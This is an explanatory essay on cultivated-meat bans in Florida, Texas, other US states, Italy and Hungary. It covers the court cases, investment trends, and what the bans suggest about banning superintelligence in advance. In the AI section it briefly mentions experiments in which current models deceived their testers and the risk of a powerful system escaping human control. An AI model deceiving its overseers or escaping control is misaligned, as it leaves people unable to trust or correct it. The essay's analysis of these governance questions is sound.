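The Commerce Clause claim was not part of the appeal. Minsky (2026) reported in *Fla. Lab-Grown Meat Ban Lacks Legal Basis, Producer Says* that Upside asked the district court in May 2026 to rule on the claim, arguing that the ban has no basis in public health and amounts to "economic protectionism". According to National Law Review's *Florida Officials Urge Federal Judge to Dismiss Constitutional Challenge to Cultivated-Meat Ban* (2026), Florida's officials asked the judge to reject the claim as vague and unsubstantiated. The court had planned a trial without a jury for 2026 but meant to reschedule it after dealing with such motions. No ruling is known as of early December 2026.

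DeSantis and Simpson publicly presented the ban as protection for farmers, which helped them with ranchers in 2024. Upside now uses those statements as evidence. Nobody makes cultivated meat in Florida, so the ban shuts out only producers from elsewhere.

Florida has a serious argument that its ban does not discriminate against other states, because it applies equally to Florida start-ups and helps a Georgia rancher who sells beef in Miami as much as a Florida rancher. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Upside therefore probably has to show that the ban discriminates against interstate commerce, not just that it burdens it. Much may depend on whether the judge sees cultivated and ordinary chicken as competing versions of one product. Florida's politicians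 spoke as if they were, since farmers would otherwise need no protection from cultivated meat.

Texas faces the same claim. According to Food Safety News' *Texas sued over cell-cultured meat ban* (2025), its ban took effect on 1 September 2025. Upside and the salmon company Wildtype sued the next day. The Institute for Justice quotes a leading sponsor telling the Texas House that "the goal of this bill is to protect our agriculture industry". Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, has also defended the ban on food safety grounds, according to FOX 4's *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says*.

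On 16 January 2026, Judge Alan Albright let the Commerce Clause claim proceed but refused to suspend the ban, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban* (2026). The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence to the other. No later ruling is known, and the ban could expire before the court issues one.

### Later bans and moratoria

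Five more states legislated between March and June 2025, and South Dakota followed in 2026. The terms below come from Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), in *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities:

| State | Enacted | Duration | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | March 2025 | Permanent | Production and sale; later also cultivated dairy |
| Montana | May 2025 | Permanent | Production and sale |
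| Nebraska | May 2025 | Permanent | Production, import, sale and marketing |
| Indiana | May 2025 | Until 30 June 2027 | Production and sale |
| Texas | June 2025 | Until 1 September 2027 | Sale for human consumption |
| South Dakota | 2026 | Until 30 June 2031 | Production and sale |

Including Florida and Alabama, eight states have passed such laws. About 75 million people live in them, or 21.5% of Americans. Three of the six later laws are moratoria, the option that Florida's senators voted down. Texas also left production legal, so a company could build a plant there and sell the meat in other states.

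Bills to ban cultivated meat failed in several states. Arizona's failed on a tie vote in 2024, and another failed there in 2026. A Georgia bill failed in 2025 and a Wyoming bill in 2026, after Tennessee had shelved its own. Another Georgia bill and bills in Oklahoma and West Virginia were still pending when Moulange and McAuliffe compiled their list. Iowa took the much narrower step of stopping state-funded schools and colleges from buying cultivated meat.

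Hungary banned the production, sale and marketing of cultivated meat despite the European Commission's objections, with exceptions for medical and veterinary purposes. Romania's 2023 proposal remains unresolved, and a French bill from the same year did not progress.

The EU has not banned cultivated meat, and the Commission is not known to have proposed a ban. Member states could still hold up a product that EFSA has found safe, because a committee of their representatives votes on each authorisation. Four or more states with over 35% of the EU's population can block a draft authorisation, and abstentions count against it. Italy, France and Austria, which wrote the January 2024 note of concern that eleven other states joined, have about 30% of the population. If Hungary and Romania voted with them, the five could block a draft. The Commission could then go to an appeal committee, as it does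 with genetically modified crops, so a blocking vote might only cause delay. Experts whom Moulange and McAuliffe consulted nevertheless saw a real risk of an EU ban.

### Did the bans slow the technology?

Investment collapsed, but most of the collapse came first. Moulange and McAuliffe give these figures, based on data from the Good Food Institute (GFI):

| Year | Investment in cultivated meat | Bans enacted in Italy and US states |
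|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $1 billion | None |
| 2022 | $922 million | None |
| 2023 | $226 million | Italy, in December |
| 2024 | $139 million | Florida and Alabama |
| 2025 | $74 million | Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas |

GFI's *State of the Industry* has since revised the 2024 figure to $144 million, which changes little. More than four-fifths of the fall in investment between 2021 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2023, when Italy's law was a few weeks old and no US state had a ban. Investors may have anticipated the bans, since Italy's government submitted its bill in April 2023, but it seems unlikely that this bill caused worldwide investment to fall by three-quarters in a year, because nobody could sell the product in Italy anyway.

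Interest rates explain part of the fall in investment. They were low in 2021, a record year for venture capital in every sector, and investment in food and farming technology rose by about 85%. Total venture capital then fell by 35% between 2022 and 2023, while investment in cultivated meat fell by 75%, so investors were also losing faith in this product in particular. More recently, cultivated meat companies have had to compete for funding with AI companies, which took roughly half of the world's venture capital in 2025.

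The figures for 2025 are better evidence for the bans' opponents. Investment in alternative proteins as a whole, which include plant-based meat, fell by 20% that year, while investment in cultivated meat fell by 49%, according to Green Queen's *Alternative Protein Funding Down by 20% in 2025*. One would expect the steeper fall if bans were scaring investors away, but also if investors were avoiding whichever products were furthest from making money. And more than half of the year's $74 million in cultivated meat investment arrived between October and December, after all five of that year's state bans had passed. A few large deals can change totals this small considerably, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

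Company failures can't be clearly attributed to the bans either. Believer Meats went bankrupt in December 2025 despite having its federal clearances. Its plant could have made 12,000 tonnes a year and was in North Carolina, which has no ban. According to Moulange and McAuliffe, the company allegedly owed its builders $34 million. Its failure mattered to the whole sector because, by 2023, about half of the venture capital had gone to five companies, including Believer, as Flynn (2026) recalled in *Sunday Edition*. SciFi Foods, which was developing cultivated beef, also went out of business, and GFI bought its cell lines so that other researchers could use them.

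The technical obstacles would exist even without the bans. Moulange and McAuliffe cite an estimate that supplying just 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's current bioreactor capacity. Costs have fallen, although many of the most impressive figures come from companies seeking investors. Industry experts also told Moulange and McAuliffe that cultivated meat must at least match the price of ordinary meat, because too few people will pay extra for it.

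Their report lists nine obstacles facing the sector and assesses which of them AI could ease. They saw some progress, even without AI, on the five technical and economic obstacles, such as the need for cheaper growth media and larger tanks. They saw none on the other four: slow regulators, political bans, reluctant consumers and lack of capital. AI also seemed to offer little help against bans, since livestock producers can use the same tools for their own lobbying. The report therefore advises funders who believe in cultivated meat to prevent further bans, and calls this a precondition for reaching consumers.

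That advice is about the future, and the report does not estimate how much investment the existing bans have prevented. It draws on a broad but unsystematic reading of the literature and five interviews, and it comes from Rethink Priorities' animal welfare department, which has reason to care about the product's success. Some of its evidence does suggest that legal permission matters a great deal to companies. At a conference in 2026, company leaders had to choose between fast-track approval, a 100,000-litre bioreactor and a massive drop in the cost of growth media. Most chose approval, because it brings in revenue, reassures investors and shows what customers think. A ban removes those benefits in the state that passes it, though slow approval was a problem long before the bans.

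No known study isolates the effect of the bans, and one would be hard to do. Comparing states with and without bans would miss most of the effect, because hardly any companies were based in the states with bans, and an investor in California who worries about a ban in Texas will cut funding to a company in California. Funding was also already falling for other reasons when the bans came.

Sales figures would not help much in measuring the bans' effect, because companies have had so little to sell. A producer that can find buyers in California for everything it makes loses almost no money that year from a ban in Florida. But the ban shrinks the future market it can describe to investors, and with both Texas and Florida closed, that loss is large. The bans probably made the industry's decline somewhat worse after 2024, but the evidence doesn't support blaming them for it.

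Approvals continued elsewhere. Israel cleared cultivated beef from Aleph Farms in January 2024. Britain allowed cultivated chicken in pet food later that year, and its food regulator has suggested it could approve products for people within five years. In 2025 the joint regulator for Australia and New Zealand approved quail from the Sydney company Vow, which was already selling it in Singapore. Wildtype's salmon passed its US safety review the same year.

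Upside, which Florida's ban kept out of the state, began selling at what it calls commercial scale in November 2026. Its chicken, a blend with soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil, is served in California restaurants, company canteens and universities. Ataman (2026) reported in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch* that caterers pay about as much for it as for premium organic chicken. The company says its 20,000-litre tanks can make more than a million pounds a year. Americans eat that much chicken in well under an hour, but it is far more than the two restaurants that offered cultivated chicken in 2023 could have served. When the moratoria in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027, legislators there will be deciding about a product already on sale in California.

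## What the bans show about banning AI in advance

Hardly anyone has used the cultivated meat bans in an argument about AI. A writer in The Lindy Newsletter came closest, suggesting that Florida's decision could prove "monumentally influential" because bans on products not yet on the shelf might become common, but the prediction was about new technologies and foods in general. Researchers who study technological restraint (deciding not to develop or use a technology, or to delay it, although someone would gain from it) have mostly looked at older cases such as nuclear power. What the meat bans imply for AI therefore has to be worked out from the facts.

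Private investors put $3.1 billion into more than 170 cultivated meat companies in about a decade, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, yet eight US states, Italy and Hungary outlawed the product. The bans show that a government can shut out a technology that might make money one day. This is some evidence against an objection that people who want governments to halt the most advanced AI often hear, that nobody can stop a technology with so much money behind it. But the investors in cultivated meat were still waiting for a profit, and a technology that already makes money is harder to shut out.

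### Restraint in other technologies

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than people think. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. People easily forget such cases, and they tend to conclude afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

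That warning applies to cultivated meat, which is too easy to dismiss as a failing product that needed no ban. It would also be a mistake to attribute much of the industry's trouble to the bans, because most of the fall in investment came before them.

Maas gives the example of England, where people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Italy's situation is similar. Its ban is probably unenforceable, but a company that doesn't know this, or doesn't want to prove it in court, will build its plant somewhere else.

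Maas did not expect restraint to be easy for AI. Restraint has been more likely where a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the idea. These features are weaker or absent in AI. Cultivated meat has the long, uncertain development and the public distaste, so it was easier to ban than AI would be.

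Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that ordinary regulation has held technologies back for decades. He was answering opponents of a long pause in AI development who argue that only a worldwide police state could enforce one. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s, because safety rules raised the cost of new plants until they were uneconomical, while the rest of the economy kept growing.

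Heninger also doubted that research simply moves abroad when one country restricts it. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities with the right people and capital, and such clusters are hard to rebuild. Copying an existing technology is much easier, so governments have a better chance of preventing an invention than of stopping its spread. The meat bans don't test this idea, because hardly any cultivated meat companies were based in the places that passed them.

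He acknowledged limits to his evidence. Most of the pauses he found lasted about fifty years, and AI researchers can work remotely and send a finished system anywhere as software. But only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, which gives regulators a bottleneck to control, and cultivated meat has no comparable one.

A ban on sales can also slow a technology's development, as AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains. The cost of making something usually falls by a similar percentage each time total output doubles. If that percentage were 20%, ten doublings would cut the cost by almost 90%. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition kept American companies from building many nuclear plants, so they missed much of the experience that lowers costs. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which discouraged further building.

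Cultivated meat could follow the same path if enough large markets close. AI Impacts was very unsure whether the mechanism would hold for AI, because a developer might make a dangerous system with little deployment. But sales also help AI companies pay for their next model.

### Who resisted what?

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could expect to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. An example would be a drug company that gives up a lucrative experiment because it might hurt the volunteers.

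The meat bans fit this definition badly, because Upside expected to gain from selling cultivated chicken in Florida and did not hold back. The state stopped the company, partly to protect farmers who would have to compete with it.

One could treat the state as the actor instead. AI Impacts does something similar with nuclear power in its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, naming "some countries" as the key actors and estimating that they gave up $1 billion to $10 billion of value a year. The list also includes genetically modified crops, the nearest relative of cultivated meat, as a plausible case that the group had not investigated. But Florida gave up very little in 2024, perhaps a future factory and some tax revenue. Its politicians also had a direct stake in the harm they said they were preventing, since ranchers vote and belong to well-organised associations. Politicians who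 can please an important group of voters while giving up almost nothing don't have to resist much temptation.

The bans are better evidence about how legislatures behave than about whether companies will restrain themselves. They show that lawmakers will act against a product before it has harmed anyone, which some people doubt they would ever do with AI, but not that they would do so when a ban means giving up a lot.

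### Comparison with a ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

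This is also an advance ban, but it targets development, while the meat bans target commerce and mostly leave research alone. A ban on selling superintelligence would not address the signatories' fear of what the system might do once built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes a draft treaty that would restrict research that materially advances work towards superintelligence, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. The meat bans offer no precedent for these research restrictions, but the draft cites one in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret by default.

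Enforcing a ban on AI would also be very different. A food inspector can take a package of cultivated chicken off a shelf. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that to restrain AI, governments would need to bring all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went nowhere else. The two kinds of ban are alike in that neither takes away a product that people already use. Existing AI systems could keep running under the plan in *The Closing Window*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise argue that ChatGPT would not have to go away, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

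The AI industry is far larger than the cultivated meat industry. OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate, it takes OpenAI a little over three weeks to bring in $3.1 billion, the amount cultivated meat companies raised in a decade. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's revenue in place, but investors have put in money expecting better models than today's, and AI companies could spend far more on fighting a ban than Upside or Wildtype could.

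Voters are nevertheless willing to obstruct a large industry. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten US states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). People can see these problems near their homes, so we can infer little from the votes about support for a ban based on a danger that nobody has experienced. The measures were also local, so a company that loses in one town can build in another.

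Cattle ranchers clearly stood to gain from the meat bans, and they were well organised. A ban on superintelligence has no equally organised group behind it. If its supporters are right about the danger, almost everyone would benefit, but people rarely lobby hard for a benefit they share with everyone else. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs are probably the nearest equivalent. They might support a ban for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI, and they might prefer one that covers the AI systems employers already use.

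Florida's ban can work while California's restaurants serve Upside's chicken, because it only has to keep the product out of Florida. A ban on superintelligence in Florida would protect nobody there if a company in California built the system and it escaped human control. AI Impacts argues that two nuclear plants carry about twice the risk of one, so a country that builds fewer plants is safer, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, regulation as effective as that of nuclear power would still be inadequate. The most important difference between the meat bans and a ban on superintelligence is that the latter would have to work everywhere, which is why the serious proposals involve treaties and chip tracking. We can learn almost nothing from the meat bans about whether governments could agree on those measures. Even inside the EU, Italy could not get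 its neighbours to accept its ban without objections.

Supporters of banning cultivated meat and supporters of banning superintelligence both rely on harm that has not happened. The first group pointed to unknown long-term effects, although the FDA had found no fault with the safety case for cultivated chicken. The second offers theoretical arguments and experiments in which current models deceived their testers, and experts disagree about how far either applies to much more capable systems. The possible harm from superintelligence is far worse than that from cultivated meat, but its severity does not show that it is likely.

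The better argument for treating AI differently is that, if the fears about superintelligence are correct, building one to test it could itself cause a disaster. Regulators can study a new food in the laboratory and, if necessary, feed it to a small number of volunteers. The danger of testing gives an advance ban on superintelligence a justification that Florida's ban never had. It also makes the ban harder to lift, because some of the evidence needed to decide whether superintelligence is safe would be too dangerous to collect. The October 2025 statement at least gives conditions for ending the prohibition, unlike the laws of Italy, Florida and Alabama, but it doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree.

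### Do early laws protect incumbents?

The meat bans can also support the opposite lesson, that legislatures should leave new technologies alone. In *Shackling American Innovation*, Paul Shapiro, a longtime advocate of cultivated meat, compared the bans to an imaginary campaign by the video rental chain Blockbuster to make streaming a crime. He was writing about food, but the analogy works for any new product that threatens an old one.

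The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes a general version of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and applies it to AI. Legislators know little about a new technology and can't foresee how people will use it. They turn to the companies that understand it for advice, and those companies care much more about the details of the law than any single voter does. The companies therefore tend to get rules that suit them. Such laws are also hard to change once the technology has moved on. Dickinson's main example is California's privacy act of 2018. Lobbyists helped to soften it, and large technology firms could afford to obey it more easily than small ones. He would rather let courts apply the general law on negligence, fraud and defective products to each new case.

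The meat bans support part of Dickinson's argument, since incumbents gained from them and legislators set no date for reviewing the evidence. But Dickinson mostly describes how regulated companies come to shape the rules they must follow, whereas the cattle associations wanted to restrict other companies. Florida's legislators also didn't need expert help to draft two short sections forbidding a product. The largest meatpackers, which could have given them technical advice, opposed the bans.

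In AI, the incumbents are the developers themselves. They might welcome costly licensing rules that keep newcomers out, and a freeze on development could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead at the time. But a ban on training the most powerful models would hurt the leaders most, because they are closest to building them. It would be odd for them to lobby for such a ban, though they might try to get the limit set just above their own best model.

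Dickinson's alternative works reasonably well for food, because people made ill by cultivated chicken could sue the producer and others could stop eating it. It works badly for irreversible harm, because courts act after the damage is done. His argument is therefore strong against detailed rules for chatbots but weaker against a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Florida's politicians wanted to protect ranchers, but that motive has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. The meat bans do give a reason to be suspicious when someone cites safety to support a ban. They suggest checking whether the supporters would profit, whether they would accept a milder measure, and what evidence would change their minds. Florida's senators failed the last of these checks when they rejected a time limit.

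### DeSantis on AI, and what states could ban

In December 2025 DeSantis proposed a set of AI laws for Florida's 2026 legislative session. They would give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, stop companies from offering AI as a licensed therapist, and keep state agencies from using Chinese AI tools such as DeepSeek. He also wanted local governments to be able to refuse large data centres. None of these proposals would stop a company from developing a more powerful model. DeSantis had banned cultivated meat outright when the industry was tiny, but he proposed to restrict only certain uses of AI, which is already a huge industry. This is what one would expect if bans are easiest before many people depend on a technology.

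Meanwhile, federal leaders were trying to limit state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) describes how Republican leaders in Congress considered using the annual defence bill to block such laws, and how President Trump then promised an executive order despite opposition from some Republican state leaders. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow innovation, much as large meatpackers had complained about food rules that vary by state. Trump signed the order that month, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order does not override a state law by itself, as DeSantis pointed out, though an act of Congress could.

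The Eleventh Circuit's ruling on cultivated chicken suggests that the wording of such an act would matter a great deal. The court held that Florida may ban the finished chicken even though federal law stops the state from regulating how an inspected plant makes it. If Congress barred states from setting rules on how companies train and test AI models but said nothing about sales, Florida could argue that it may ban the sale of companion chatbots for children, for example, even though it may not require their makers to test them for safety. As with cultivated meat, states would have a legal reason to ban a product rather than regulate how it is made.

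Congress could easily close this gap. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models and systems, with some exceptions, but the Senate removed it. The moratorium would probably have covered a state ban on a type of AI model. The Eleventh Circuit also interpreted only one poultry statute, and courts outside its three states don't have to follow its ruling. Even if a state ban on selling superintelligence survived in court, it would not stop a company from building the system in another state.

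### Would the meat bans outlast advanced AI?

People who work on animal welfare disagree about what would happen to the bans if AI solved the technical problems of cultivated meat by finding cheap growth media, designing tanks that work at scale, and making the product taste like ordinary meat. Even then, producers would need permission to sell it.

Moulange and McAuliffe doubted that AI would help much against the bans. If AI helped cultivated meat succeed, opposition could even grow. Ranchers in Florida have lost nothing to cultivated meat so far, and many would fight much harder against a product that was cheaper than beef. Shoppers might also distrust food that arrived in every supermarket within a few years, before anyone could know its long-term effects.

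Others expect governments to lift the bans if cultivated meat becomes cheap and good. States that allowed it would get the factories, and people elsewhere would see what they were missing. Governments already subsidise farmers and could pay them more instead of banning their competitors. In the EU, a producer with an authorised product could challenge national bans as barriers to trade. That outcome is plausible over a few decades, but Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops shows that a restriction can last long after scientists have found little to justify it.

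A more radical objection is that both sides assume society will change too little. An AI that could do the work of top scientists cheaply, in as many copies as anyone wanted, would redesign bioreactors, but it could also put most people out of work and transform governments. Farm lobbies might then matter very little. Assuming that legislatures would carry on as before is itself a doubtful prediction. The reply is that institutions and tastes may change more slowly than technology. For instance, the law may require a human official to make the final decision, or people may go on preferring the food they know.

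The bans hardly matter if AI that changes politics beyond recognition arrives soon after AI that can solve the biology of cultivated meat. If the gap is ten years, their legal form could matter a lot. The three state moratoria will lapse unless legislators renew them, but lifting the permanent bans in five other states would require legislators to vote against the ranchers.
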